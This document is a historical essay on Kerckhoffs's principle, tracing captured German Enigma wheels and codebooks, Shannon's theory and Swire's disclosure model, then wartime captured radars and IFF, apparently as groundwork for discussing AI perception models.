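If a German inquiry had correctly concluded in 1943 that the Allies were reading Enigma, the armed forces could have improved the machine's security with designs they already had. One was the *Lückenfüllerwalze*, a wheel with adjustable notches. On an ordinary wheel, fixed notches determined when the next wheel turned, and codebreakers relied on knowing this. Adjustable notches would have made the pattern of movement part of the key. The Army Security Agency believed that this wheel alone would probably have defeated Allied attempts to read Enigma after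 1942, if the Germans had produced and installed enough of them.

A new wheel for the Enigma was ready for production in February 1943, but the authorities put off the decision because they still considered the machine secure. At security conferences between November 1944 and January 1945, officers said they were worried that the machine had not changed throughout the war, and they approved the new wheel. A factory had nearly finished an order for 12,000 when the war ended.

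The Germans introduced a reflector with wiring that users could change. This made another long-lived part of the design more like a key, and American codebreakers had to develop a new machine to attack it. But the air force used the reflector incorrectly, and the Allies solved its traffic. The army found it too much trouble and used it properly on only one key, late in the war. The navy never introduced it.

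The German navy could have made some improvements without a new factory order. *R.I.P. 401* points out that crews could have cut extra notches in the existing wheels on board their ships, which would have made the wheels turn less predictably without changing their wiring. This would have been much faster than distributing new machines, but the navy first had to recognise that the old ones needed repair.

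### From loss to replacement

The most useful way to compare these cases is to add up the time the owner takes to notice a loss and the time the owner then takes to replace what was lost. Until the replacement is complete, the enemy can use the secret against new messages, though he may need some of that time to learn how, as the British did with the SKM codebook.

| Secret and date of loss | When the owner accepted the loss | When the owner replaced it |
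|---|---|---|
| HVB codebook, August 1914 | By November 1914 | Early 1916 |
| SKM codebook, August 1914 | Dismissed warnings | May 1917 |
| Wiring of the army's first Enigma wheels, by early 1933 | Partly, from late 1939 | Not before the war ended |
| Codebooks from the submarine I-1, January 1943 | Almost immediately | Changes in effect by mid-April 1943 |
| Naval Cipher No. 3, before May 1943 | May 1943 | 10 June 1943 |

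The HVB and the wheels remained exposed for different reasons. The Germans knew about the HVB within three months but took more than a year to withdraw it, so being better at detecting the loss would not have helped much. After nearly seven years, they had good evidence that the wheels were exposed too, but they misunderstood it. They changed the procedure that the Poles had first exploited, but the Poles' knowledge of the wiring remained as useful as before.

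Replacing keys regularly limits the exposure even if the owner doesn't notice a loss, and emergency changes can shorten it further, if the enemy cannot predict the new key from the old one. A cipher wheel with no replacement date has no such limit, so noticing its loss is far more important.

Replacing a key after a capture can end the exposure, but an enemy who has learned how to recover keys will start work on the new one. How long that takes depends on what the owner changed. Venus delayed American codebreakers by less than an hour, whereas the planned changes of early 1942, which included the fourth wheel and a new weather codebook, kept Hut 8 from reading current submarine traffic for more than ten months.

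## Where does the rule that the enemy knows the design come from?

The rule predates these losses, so cipher designers cannot have drawn it from them. Auguste Kerckhoffs stated it in *La cryptographie militaire* in January 1883, 31 years before the Magdeburg ran aground and 45 years before the German army began sending Enigma messages by radio. Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, was writing for French officers and argued mainly against the codebook.

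### What Kerckhoffs meant by secrecy

In 1883 the French army, with rare exceptions, let only its commanders-in-chief use cipher. General Lewal, a former head of the army's staff college, wanted every general, regimental commander and commander of a column or post to have one. Kerckhoffs agreed, but he thought the existing methods could not stay secure if they were distributed so widely. A few people who write to each other for a short time can use any number of ingenious tricks, but an army needs one method that will last indefinitely. Its commanders cannot agree on a new one whenever they like, and they should never carry anything that would help an enemy read their messages.

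He set six requirements for a military system:

1. It must be indecipherable in practice, if not mathematically.
2. It must not require secrecy, and must be able to fall into enemy hands without harm.
3. The correspondents must be able to communicate and remember the key without written notes, and to change it at will.
4. It must work by telegraph.
5. It must be portable, and one person must be able to operate it.
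6. It must be easy to use, without mental strain or a long list of rules.

Nobody disputed that a system should be portable, simple and usable by telegraph. The other three requirements were controversial, including the second, which cryptographers now call Kerckhoffs's principle.

He used "secret" to mean the material part of the system, such as tables, dictionaries and mechanical devices, rather than the key. He mentioned a Spaniard who stole the cipher of Napoleon's general Suchet and used it to help recapture two towns, but his argument did not depend on treachery. He reasoned that if too many people hold the secret part, any engagement involving one of them can compromise it. He condemned the code dictionary that the French army was using on that ground alone.

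Kerckhoffs applied the same test to a device he admired. The Austrian colonel Fleissner had improved the grille, a perforated plate that the writer turns to scatter the letters of a message over a square. The improved grille seemed indecipherable to Kerckhoffs, but he rejected it for use in war, chiefly because it absolutely required secrecy.

The naval Enigma would also have failed Kerckhoffs's test, even if its wheels had been perfect. It relied on an indicator book and bigram tables, which were secret tables of the kind he objected to, and on monthly key sheets that nobody could have memorised.

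### Why he distrusted changes of key

Some authorities told Kerckhoffs that he was asking too much. They argued that an order in war matters for only three or four hours, so a cipher that takes the enemy that long to solve is good enough. They added that if the cipher has weaknesses, the army can always change the key.

Kerckhoffs gave two replies. First, some messages stay important for longer than a day, such as a report from the commander of a besieged town to the army coming to relieve him. Second, once the enemy have solved one message, they can immediately read every other message in the same key, including new ones sent from anywhere in the army. Kerckhoffs considered the ability to change keys essential, but he also called it a deceptive advantage that nobody should count on amid the upheavals of a long campaign.

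The United States later showed that an army could rely on this rule, at considerable expense. *A History of U.S. Communications Security* (Boak, 1973) describes how. It contains lectures that David Boak gave in 1966 to new employees of the National Security Agency (NSA), which supplies American forces with ciphers. Most American keys and codes lasted 24 hours, and a few codes lasted only six. Each went only to the units that had to communicate with each other, so similar artillery units in the Pacific and Europe would hold different codes. The agency was producing about five million copies of codes a year.

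Boak accepted the argument, which Kerckhoffs had rejected, that a few minutes' or hours' protection may be enough. He said an artillery spotter could use a code on a slip of paper, because it has to stay unbroken only until the shell lands. The two men disagree less than they seem to, because Kerckhoffs was objecting to a weak cipher with one key shared by a whole army, whereas the American codes served small groups and expired quickly.

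Gantmann and Akhawe point out in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that people who quote the second requirement often forget the third. The two belong together because an owner whose security depends entirely on a key needs a way to replace it when he loses it.

### Shannon's version

The American mathematician Claude Shannon gave the rule its mathematical form in 1949 in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, which assumes that the enemy knows the system. He had first presented the material in a report that the US government kept confidential for a time.

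Shannon defined a secrecy system as a set of reversible transformations, one for each key. If the sender chooses key *i*, the transformation T*ᵢ* turns the message M into the cryptogram E:

E = T*ᵢ* M

The enemy knows the whole set of transformations and how likely the sender is to choose each key, but not which key the sender chose. All the secrecy therefore comes from the other keys the sender might have chosen. A system with only one key has no secrecy, because the enemy can reverse the transformation as easily as the intended receiver can.

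Shannon introduced this assumption to make the problem mathematically tractable. He expected readers to object that codebreakers often do not know which system they face, and he had two answers.

One reason for the rule was that a secret choice of system is effectively part of the key. If the enemy knows only that the sender used one of three types of cipher, he can treat the type as the first part of an unknown key and estimate how likely each one is. If all three are equally likely and take the same work to test, hiding the choice triples his work. Hiding one design among a thousand would multiply it by 1,000, but adding three random letters to the key would multiply the number of keys by 17,576, and the sender could change those letters the next day.

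This answer is less convincing when the design contains a lot of randomness. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to wire a single Enigma wheel, compared with 9.3 × 10²² daily settings for the naval machine once the enemy knows the wiring. By Shannon's reckoning, the Germans gained more from hiding one wheel than from hiding the daily key. Rejewski could recover the wheel anyway because the army used the same wiring for every message, so the number of possible choices matters less than how long one choice stays in use.

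Shannon's other answer, which covers that case, was that the assumption is "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because the owner must expect the enemy to find out the system eventually. He applied this even to a new system that the enemy could not yet have imagined. He compared the assumption to the one in game theory that the opponent finds out a player's strategy.

Shannon's words "in the long run" allow for a design to stay secret for some time after it enters service. The wiring of the German army's first Enigma wheels, for example, stayed secret for more than four years. An owner who adopts the rule stops relying on this period of secrecy because he cannot tell when it will end.

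*Codes and Ciphers*, an undated American text from the papers of the cryptologist William Friedman, similarly says that an enemy who knows the general system but not the key should be unable to read any *properly enciphered* message. The qualification matters because the Germans sent a great many Enigma messages that were not properly enciphered.

### A cipher that needs no secrecy

Kerckhoffs expected critics to say that no system could be completely indecipherable if the enemy knew how it worked. He conceded that such a system could not be mathematically indecipherable, but insisted that it could be indecipherable in practice.

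Shannon proved that a cipher can have what he called perfect secrecy, which means that the enemy learns nothing about which message a cryptogram contains by intercepting it. Every possible message is as likely afterwards as it was before. This holds even if the enemy knows the system and has unlimited time and staff.

Perfect secrecy requires at least as many keys as possible messages, so the sender uses up key as fast as he sends text. With a shorter key, each intercepted letter rules out some possibilities, until usually only one message fits. For a simple substitution cipher in English, Shannon put that point at about 30 letters.

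A perfect cipher needs a key as long as all the messages it protects. Nobody could remember such a key, so the cipher breaks Kerckhoffs's third requirement. Supplying that much key is also difficult. In fiscal year 1972, the NSA printed 86,000 one-time pads, which are blocks of random key that the user destroys as he goes. According to Boak, they went mainly to agents and special operations or served as a backup for machines. For most traffic, the agency used machines that stretched a short key over many messages, and relied on the enemy being unable to do the work needed to solve those messages.

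### The argument in five premises

Kerckhoffs and Shannon each gave part of the case for the rule. Put together, it runs like this:

1. The design goes wherever the equipment goes, so many copies are exposed to the enemy.
2. He will probably get one of them, and the owner may not notice.
3. The owner needs a long time to replace a design.
4. The owner can replace a small key quickly.
5. Some system that does the job stays secure when the enemy knows everything except the key.

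The owner should therefore choose a system of that kind and concentrate on protecting and changing the key.

The risk that the enemy gets a copy grows with the number of copies. If each of *n* copies has the same small chance *p* of being lost to the enemy, and the losses are independent, the chance that the enemy gets at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table shows how quickly this chance grows, using 0.1% for *p* as an illustration.

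| Copies in service | Chance that the enemy gets at least one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

The number of years matters as much as the number of copies. If each machine has a 0.1% risk of being lost in a year, then 1,000 machines in service for five years also have a 99.3% chance of at least one loss. In 1966 there were about 25,000 copies of the KL-7, an American rotor cipher machine. At the same rate, the chance of losing none in a year would be about one in 70 billion.

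Real losses are not independent, because an enemy who overruns a headquarters may take ten machines at once. If the 1,000 machines always stayed in groups of ten and the enemy captured whole groups, he would have only 100 separate chances, and the probability of his capturing at least one machine would fall from 63% to 9.5%. Clustering can therefore make the risk much smaller, but a large force would still have many groups.

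The same formula shows why it helps to change keys often. Suppose 1,000 units carry only the current key, and each again has a 0.1% chance of capture in a year. The chance that the enemy captures a key while it is in use is about 8% for a monthly key and 0.27% for a daily one. The design has a 63% chance of being captured in the first year, and the enemy still knows it after the keys change. Ships at sea could not get the full benefit of changing keys because they had to carry future ones. That is how the British obtained the June 1941 keys from the München before June began.

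The owner also has to allow for losses he never hears about. Boak told his students that talk of "breaking the U.S. code" was nonsense, because the agency divided its traffic among thousands of separate, frequently changing keys and codes. He thought an undiscovered penetration would be the nearest thing to such a catastrophe.

He also explained why old designs stay in use. Users have already paid for the equipment, trained people to run it and stocked parts, while a replacement needs a new budget, new training and often a costly installation. Users were reluctant to give up even machines that worked badly, and the agency could insist on a retirement date only when the security problems were very grave. The German fleet had refused a new codebook in 1916 for similar reasons of convenience.

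### Does any system stay secure once the enemy knows it?

Cipher systems are likely to be lost to the enemy and slow to replace, so a secret design will not stay secret for as long as its owner needs it, but it doesn't follow that he has anything better to rely on. If no suitable system stays secure once the enemy knows its design, the owner cannot follow the rule. He can only hide the design for as long as possible and prepare to replace it.

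For ciphers, a better alternative exists, though it took time to develop. Boak said that the NSA could hand an enemy analyst reams of plain text with the exactly matching cipher text, and with most of its modern machines the analyst still could not recover the key or read any other message. Older machines could not withstand this, so their operators had to paraphrase messages, or cut them in half and send the second part first, to keep the enemy from getting a good crib. The KL-7, introduced in 1955, was the first American machine for very large networks that made such precautions unnecessary.

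Even a good design has to be updated. Rejewski concluded that the Germans would have done better to send their starting positions unenciphered. KL-7 operators sent theirs unenciphered until about 1962, when the NSA ended the practice because codebreaking had advanced.

A cipher machine can also physically leak the messages that its mathematics protects. During the Second World War, American forces used a Bell Telephone device that mixed messages with key, either from one-time tapes or from a rotor machine. A one-time tape, properly used, gives perfect secrecy. But a Bell engineer noticed that each time the mixer moved a step, a spike appeared on an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory, and his colleagues found they could read the message from the spikes. The army's Signal Corps did not believe this would work in the field, so Bell's engineers set up in a building in New York about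 80 feet from one of its cipher centres and recorded signals for an hour. According to Boak, three or four hours later they had produced about three-quarters of the plain text without solving the cipher.

An owner who assumes that the enemy has the design should also assume that the enemy has the finished equipment and can measure everything it emits. A mathematical description of the cipher would not have revealed the spikes, but an enemy who captured a mixer could have found them as Bell did.

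### Three ways to read the rule

People use Kerckhoffs's principle to support three different policies:

- Do not let security depend on keeping the design secret.
- When testing a system and planning for losses, assume that the enemy has the design.
- Publish the design.

An owner can follow the first two policies and still classify everything, which is roughly what the NSA did. Boak said that every machine he had described, up to the equipment for satellites, was classified and had to be accounted for, yet each also had some settings that changed at least once a day. The agency kept the same wiring in a set of KL-7 rotors for one to eight years. Boak called the wiring a "secondary variable" because the machine's security did not depend greatly on changing it often. He called an enemy's reconstruction of the key lists "absolutely the worst thing that can happen to us".

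This does not prove that the NSA assumed the Soviet Union had its machines. Daily changes also limit how much traffic a codebreaker can collect under one key, which is useful even if he has never seen the machine. But Boak's ranking is the one Kerckhoffs would have wanted, since the agency guarded the key even more closely than the design.

Kerckhoffs urged the war ministry to give up secret methods altogether and accept only a system that military schools could teach openly, students could describe to anyone, and neighbouring countries could copy. Some cryptographers say he never asked anyone to publish, but that is true only of his second requirement, two pages earlier, which asks that a system be fit to fall into enemy hands and doesn't require its owner to hand it over.

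Kerckhoffs's main reason was his belief that only officers who had studied cryptography and learned to break ciphers would avoid the blunders that give away the key of even the best system. He had seen how badly the existing arrangements worked. One Sunday during the Russo-Turkish war, the ministry received an enciphered message from a French attaché while the head of the cipher office was away. The minister asked a staff officer to try it without the key. The officer solved it in a few hours, and Kerckhoffs wrote that it was fortunate he was the minister's son.

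### When does publication help the defender?

In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), Peter Swire, an American law professor who had worked on encryption policy in the Clinton administration, tries to explain why computer scientists and soldiers give opposite advice about secrecy. He uses the example of a pit covered with leaves, which works well against the first intruder. If that intruder survives, or if his friends see him fall, the next one walks around it. The defender can restore the surprise by filling in old pits and digging new ones at random between attacks, so that even a perfect map of the last arrangement is useless.

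Changing a cipher's key after a capture restores secrecy only if the enemy cannot predict the new key. The German navy's emergency procedure made the new key predictable because it shifted all the old settings by a few fixed amounts.

Swire contrasts the pit with a hidden camera, which an intruder can walk past many times without learning it is there. A secret therefore lasts longer if an attacker learns little about it from each attack.

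Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, turned these ideas into a general model. It sorts cases by how much disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders:

| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Little help to attackers | Public domain | Open source |
| Much help to attackers | Military | Information sharing |

Supporters of open source software, whose code anyone can read, assume that attackers will learn little from disclosure, that outsiders will improve the design, and that the improvements will reach other people who need them. Swire argues that these assumptions often fail in a military setting, where disclosure tends to help only the attacker. An armed force can identify its own people and order them to adopt a better defence, so it can inform its units without telling the whole world.

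Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) calls the paper behind the model great but only "semi-mathematical", since the model ranks each factor as high or low without numbers. An owner therefore cannot use it to work out how much help to attackers would outweigh a given improvement in the defence.

Dave Aitel (2004), of the security company Immunity, objected more strongly in a reply to *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (2004), Swire's mailing-list message announcing the article. Aitel took Swire to be claiming that computer security and physical security do not necessarily differ, and thought this simply wrong. He pointed out that a person would know if someone had stolen his chair today, but might not know if someone had hacked his computer. The difference is real, but it depends on whether the thief takes an object or copies the information in it, not on whether the target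 is physical or a computer. The Italian burglars who photographed the Black Code opened a physical safe with keys, and the Americans did not notice.

Swire's own reasoning also suggests that a military cipher is an unusual military secret. He thinks secrecy works badly for things that attackers can test easily and repeatedly, and he includes encryption algorithms among them. Anyone with a receiver can collect radio messages every day without risk, and may learn something from each one. An enemy can't safely test a minefield thousands of times. Whether secrecy will work therefore depends more on how often the enemy can try, and what he learns each time, than on whether the secret belongs to an army.

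### Hiding a design and relying on it

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity" And What They Mean for Transparent AI*, defend openness and argue against making obscurity the main defence. But they concede that if a designer has built the best available protection into a system, keeping quiet about how it works may make an attacker's job harder, because he has to work that out first.

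Hall and colleagues still object to obscurity for two reasons. It creates a false sense of security, and over time it tends to produce weaker designs because fewer people look for flaws. The lack of a published attack does not protect the owner from someone who finds a flaw independently. But Hall and colleagues do not want everyone to publish everything immediately. They describe the common practice of telling the developer first and the public after there has been time for a repair. They also cite a warning that open code improves security only if people study it and the developers fix the flaws those people find.

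They write that Kerckhoffs required a system to be secure even against an enemy who knows everything about its "design and parameters". This overstates his requirement, which assumed that the enemy did not have the key. The difference matters in a discussion of AI because "parameters" is also the usual word for a model's weights.

For a military cipher, the five premises justify not depending on secrecy and assuming disclosure. Justifying publication requires a further premise, that outside critics will find flaws the owner's staff would miss and that the owner will fix them before an enemy can benefit. Boak told the agency's analysts that they were a mere handful, trying to outthink an opposing force perhaps 100 times as large. This unintentionally supports publication, since such a small, closed group could use more help.

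But owners can also get criticism of a design without publishing it. The Allies tested their own ciphers far more realistically than the Germans did, and neither side had published its designs. The wartime record is therefore clearer evidence for serious testing than for publication.

### What does Enigma add?

Enigma is a weaker example of Kerckhoffs's principle than its fame suggests. The Germans had planned for the capture of machines, so in that sense they had accepted the rule, but they wrongly believed that Enigma satisfied it.

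The machine failed Kerckhoffs's first requirement, that a system be indecipherable in practice, because of its structural flaws, the cribs in its traffic and its users' procedures. An owner who follows the rule about capture is still in danger if the cipher has such faults.

Hiding the wiring gained the Germans a little time. The unknown wheel and reflector introduced in July 1943 kept Hut 8 out of the submarines' main cipher for less than three weeks. The changes of February 1942 had kept it out for more than ten months, even though it already knew the wiring. The British had more cribs and faster bombes by 1943, which accounts for some of the difference. Still, the comparison suggests that the amount of work needed to break the cipher protected the Germans for much longer than the secrecy of the design did.

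Codebooks such as the SKM are better evidence for the rule, because the lost book contained most of the secret and the navy took years to replace it.

Enigma better supports his less famous advice that officers should learn to break ciphers. Lieutenant Frowein's attack on the three-wheel machine persuaded the German navy to order new wheels, but he did not develop it until 1944, about sixteen years after the army began sending Enigma messages by radio.

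## What happened when sensors were captured instead of ciphers?

A perception model has more in common with a radar than with a cipher machine. Two people who use a cipher share a key and want to understand each other, while a radar operator is looking for aircraft whose crews don't want to be found. A radar sends out radio pulses and measures distance by how long the echo takes to return. An enemy can defeat it without deciphering anything, by hiding the echo among false ones, masking it with noise, or tracing the pulses back to the transmitter. Four captures between 1942 and 1976 show how much having the radar itself helped an enemy.

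### Parts from Bruneval

On the night of 27 February 1942, British paratroopers raided a German radar site at Bruneval, in Normandy, and brought back parts of a Würzburg, a radar that directed anti-aircraft guns, searchlights and, for a time, night fighters. Britain already knew that Germany had two kinds of radar from an anonymous letter, which R. V. Jones describes in the CIA's *Scientific Intelligence*. The parts showed how one of them worked. TRE, Britain's main radar laboratory, wrote the *Final Technical Report on the German RDF Equipment Captured at Bruneval*. In a comment on that report, Hans Jucker highlights the receiver, which the Germans had designed to make echoes stand out from noise almost as well as theory allows. The British could not have learned this by intercepting the radar's signals, because a receiver transmits nothing.

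The most effective countermeasure needed much less information. A strip of metal foil reflects a radar pulse best when it is half a wavelength long, and an aircraft with a suitable receiver could measure the radar's frequency from a distance. The Würzburg worked at about 500 MHz, a wavelength of 60 cm, so the strips had to be 30 cm long. Air Vice-Marshal Jack Furner, a wartime navigator, says in a seminar published by the Royal Air Force Historical Society (2003) that bombers dropped the strips, code-named Window, in bundles, and that 2,000 of them looked like one heavy bomber on radar.

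The RAF first used Window over Hamburg on 24 July 1943, nearly 17 months after the Bruneval raid. MiGFlug's *The Bruneval Raid* says the captured parts contributed directly to the decision to use it. But Furner recalls that British leaders had argued about Window for a year, partly because Fighter Command wanted proof that its own radar could cope with foil. The historian Jonathan Boff, in *What did Britain really gain from the daring 1942 Bruneval raid?*, thinks the raid did little to reduce bomber casualties. Boff is probably closer to the truth, since the length of the foil strips depended only on the radar's wavelength and the delay had other causes.

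The RAF lost 12 aircraft over Hamburg, or 1.5 per cent of the force, compared with a previous average of about 5 per cent. The advantage soon shrank as German operators learned to pick out bombers by their speed and fighter pilots relied less on instructions from the ground. By the end of August the RAF had lost 40 of 600 bombers in a single raid on Peenemünde. Weapons and Warfare dates two modifications of the Würzburg radar to November. One distinguished moving bombers from nearly motionless foil, but only in favourable conditions.

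### A bomber radar near Rotterdam

H2S was a British radar that showed bomber crews a rough picture of the ground. The RAF had to carry it over enemy territory to use it. On 3 February 1943 a Stirling bomber crashed near Rotterdam carrying a set that worked at a wavelength of about 10 cm. Germany had closed its laboratories for such short waves the previous November, and its air ministry had declared the decision irrevocable less than three weeks before the crash.

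*The German Wartime Struggle to catch up with Allied Power Magnetron Technology* (Bauer, 2009) reports that the Germans set up a committee of experts with far-reaching powers within two weeks. It first met on 22 February. German engineers went on to build a ground receiver that took bearings on bombers that were using H2S, an airborne receiver that led night fighters to them, a jammer, and a radar based on the British one.

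Later H2S sets worked at 3 cm. The RAF wanted the shorter wavelength for its sharper picture, but the change must also have hampered receivers built for 10 cm. At either wavelength, any crew that switched on the radar sent out a signal that a fighter could follow.

### The night fighter at Woodbridge

At 4.25 a.m. on 13 July 1944, a German Junkers 88 landed at Woodbridge in Suffolk. The pilot had flown in the opposite direction by mistake, was nearly out of fuel and thought he was near Berlin. British air intelligence completed a report on the aircraft in three days, and Aircrew Remembered's *German Ju 88 Lands at RAF Woodbridge* reproduces it.

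The aircraft's SN-2 radar worked at about 90 MHz, a wavelength of 3.3 metres, so jamming it called for foil about 1.7 metres long. Heroes of Our Time's *One of Our Junkers Has Landed* confirms that the Window foil then in use did not jam it. The aircraft also carried Flensburg, a receiver that guided fighters to British bombers by homing on Monica, the small radar that warned bomber crews of fighters behind them.

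The new radar had also made the British Serrate receiver far less useful. Since June 1943, British fighters had used Serrate to hunt German fighters by homing on their older radar. One squadron made 1,180 contacts in its first three months with Serrate, but only seven in July 1944. Later that year the RAF began using a jammer against the SN-2. Another squadron first flew with a new version of Serrate in January 1945, six months after the landing.

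The changes that followed the Woodbridge landing seem to have saved fewer aircrew than the many thousands Aircrew Remembered credits them with. The historian Alfred Price estimated that the whole British jamming effort saved about 7,000, and the Allied armies' advance through the German defences in France and Belgium also reduced losses in the autumn of 1944.

### The MiG-25 in Japan

On 6 September 1976 the Soviet pilot Viktor Belenko defected by flying his MiG-25 interceptor to Hakodate, Japan. According to the CIA's *Former Soviet Pilot Viktor Belenko's Knee Pad Notebook with Flight Data*, the Japanese government limited American access and sent the aircraft back in 30 crates. An American team of eleven still spent five days examining it at Hakodate, and Japanese and American specialists continued the work at another base.

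The US Defense Intelligence Agency's preliminary findings, dated 24 September, are in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Japan* (1976) folder. The radar appeared to use ordinary vacuum tubes. The examiners found no evidence that it used Doppler processing, which separates moving objects from still ones by the change in frequency of their echoes, or that it could pick out aircraft flying below. If these findings were right, a pilot could exploit the weakness by flying low.

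Without waiting to see what the Americans would do, Soviet planners decided as an emergency measure to give every MiG-25P interceptor a new radar, according to Microwave Journal's *Got You Covered*. To save time, they enlarged the MiG-23's radar. The new radar could look down, though with 30 per cent less range, and it resisted jamming better.

| Sensor and date of capture | How the enemy responded | How long it took | What the owner changed |
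|---|---|---|---|
| Würzburg, February 1942 | Foil, which probably did not depend on the capture | Nearly 17 months until first use | Modified the sets about four months after the foil appeared |
| H2S, February 1943 | Homing receivers, a jammer and a German radar based on it | Two weeks to form a committee | Moved from 10 cm to 3 cm, mainly for a better picture |
| SN-2, July 1944 | A jammer and new homing receivers | Three days for a report, six months for a new Serrate | Apparently still using it in January 1945 |
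| MiG-25 radar, September 1976 | Study of its weaknesses | 18 days for a first report | Ordered a new radar for every aircraft |

### Did the owners notice?

Jamming alerts its target, and German operators could see at once that something was wrong over Hamburg. An enemy who only listens can stay hidden, as the codebreakers at Bletchley Park did. The Germans had had the Flensburg receiver since November 1943, eight months before the Woodbridge landing. According to *Electronic and Information Warfare*, a textbook chapter, they also tracked RAF aircraft from 1942 by picking up reflections of Britain's own coastal radar signals, and the British did not realise this until 1944.

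A capture could be hidden from the side that lost the equipment. The RAF Museum's *Junkers Ju88 R1* describes how the crew of an earlier night fighter defected to Scotland. They radioed that an engine was on fire and dropped three life rafts into the sea so their comrades would think they had drowned.

Owners could also mistake other interference for an enemy attack. In the late summer of 1944 the RAF was convinced that the Germans were jamming one of its older night-fighter radars, so it retuned all the sets in the group that supported its bombers. This did not help, because the interference came largely from the RAF's own foil.

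### Why a radar has no real key

A radar operator cannot shut the enemy out by changing a setting, as a cipher operator can by changing the key. The echo depends on the wavelength and on the object's size, shape and material, and he cannot stop a 30 cm strip from reflecting a 60 cm wave. He can sometimes change the wavelength, but only within the limits of his transmitter and aerial, and the enemy can measure the new wavelength as soon as he transmits.

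The range of possible settings may be very small. In 1940 German bombers navigated by a radio beam, Knickebein, which they picked up with the receivers they already carried for landing in bad weather. The beam used one of three frequencies. The choice among them provided less than two bits of key, compared with 76 for the naval Enigma, and anyone who picked up the beam knew which frequency it was using.

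Some radars do contain a changing secret. A random number generator decides whether to delay each pulse, so a jammer cannot predict when the next one will arrive. Because the jammer has to wait for each pulse before replying, its false echoes can only make an aircraft seem farther away than it is. The radar can then ignore them by responding only to the earliest echo. The operator has no key to distribute, and if the generator is good, a captured set won't help the enemy predict the next pulse.

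This secret protects only against an enemy who needs to predict the pulses. An enemy can avoid predicting them by sending a burst long enough to cover every possible delay, or by dropping foil, which reflects a pulse whenever it arrives. Foil can also force the operator to switch to Doppler processing, which works better with continuous waves and makes random delays difficult.

### Settings kept for war

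Since an enemy can record any setting that a radar uses, armed forces keep some settings unused until war. These wartime reserve modes may be frequencies, pulse patterns or ways of processing echoes. An enemy who has recorded only the radar's peacetime signals, even for years, may have no jammer ready for the new ones.

The RAF similarly introduced a new frequency during the Hamburg raids for Gee, a radio navigation aid that the Germans were jamming. Furner says the change reduced the jamming "temporarily at least". The SN-2 gave the Germans the same kind of advantage for longer, because the British had prepared their foil and receivers for other frequencies.

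A reserve mode resembles Swire's pit covered with leaves, which works best against the first intruder. Once the owner uses the mode, the enemy can start recording it and building a countermeasure. An enemy who captures a set may discover the mode even earlier, since the equipment must already be able to produce it. A reserve mode therefore protects better against listening than against capture. Keeping it secret also prevents crews from practising openly with the settings they will need most.

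### A key for friends

Radar let operators detect aircraft too far away to recognise, so they needed a way to identify friendly ones. In 1937 the British tried running a wire along an aircraft's fuselage and switching it on and off in a pattern, which made the radar echo grow and shrink. In 1939 the US Navy put rotating rods on a destroyer for the same purpose. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1993), part of a study for the US Congress, notes that an enemy could easily copy the rods.

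Engineers turned to transponders, which answer a radio query with a signal of their own and are the basis of identification friend or foe (IFF). The Germans found they could locate Allied aircraft by triggering the aircraft's early transponders. The British did the same to German fighters with a device called Perfectos, which one squadron first used in November 1944. Many early systems also replied with a serial number or a code of the day, which an enemy could overhear and repeat.

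Cryptography addresses both problems. In a typical scheme, the questioner sends a number he has not used before. The transponder combines it with a secret key and returns the result, which the questioner checks against his own calculation. An old reply is useless because the number has changed. If the questioner also encrypts the query, as in the Mark XII system that NATO introduced in the 1960s, a transponder can ignore queries from anyone without the key.

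IFF fits Kerckhoffs's principle well. Civil and military transponders use the same two frequencies, 1.03 and 1.09 GHz, which date from a system that American engineers began developing in 1942. An enemy who captures a military transponder can impersonate a friend only while he has a valid key, and the transponder's owner can change the key.

### An enemy will not answer

The key works because a friend has it and wants the questioner to recognise him. An aircraft that gives the right answer is almost certainly friendly, but a silent one may be an enemy, a neutral, an ally without the equipment or a friend with a broken transponder. The Office of Technology Assessment points out that this ambiguity matters most to the side that controls the air. Suppose an area contains 980 friendly aircraft and 20 enemy ones, and 5 per cent of the friendly ones fail to answer. The questioner then gets no reply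 from 49 friends and 20 enemies. If he fires at every silent aircraft, 71 per cent of his targets will be friends.

He therefore needs a way to recognise enemies as well, which engineers call non-cooperative recognition. DVIDS's *Fixes Touted to Combat Friendly Fire Casualties* describes the general method of measuring a target's signature and comparing it with a library. One signature comes from the spinning blades in a jet engine, which shift the frequency of the radar echo in a characteristic way. This identifies the engine rather than the aircraft, and the Boeing 757 airliner and the C-17 military transport have the same type. A radar with very short pulses can pick out separate parts of an airframe. An ordinary pulse lasts about a microsecond and is 300 metres long, but a five-nanosecond pulse is 1.5 metres long. The echo changes with the viewing angle, so the library must cover every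 hostile type from all sides.

Even a perfect match may not show whose aircraft it is. In the 1991 Gulf War, allies and enemies flew some of the same types of aircraft. According to *Avoiding Fratricide*, a chapter of the same study, friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat in that war.

A cryptographic key cannot make an enemy aircraft identify itself, because its crew have no reason to keep the key or answer correctly. The radar's owner can keep only his own side of the process secret, such as which features he measures and how he weighs them. The Office of Technology Assessment therefore wanted the recognition algorithms to be "strictly secret" and not shared with all allies, because an enemy who knew the chosen features could suppress or alter them. Kerckhoffs rejected this kind of dependence on a secret design.

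### Which premises hold for sensors?

The premises about exposure and loss hold at least as well for sensors as for ciphers. The RAF could not bomb by H2S without flying it over Germany. In all four cases, the enemy obtained an example. The Bruneval raid and Belenko's defection were obvious to the owners, but when a bomber failed to return, the RAF could not tell whether its radar had survived.

Sensors were also slow to replace, but their owners could sometimes modify them faster than the German navy replaced its codebooks. Modifying the Würzburg radar took about four months and only partly restored its performance. Software updates may shorten the delay for modern sensors.

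The owner of an IFF system can quickly replace a small key, but the radars had no such key. Switching to a new frequency or a reserve mode gave some protection, but there were few choices and the enemy could observe them.

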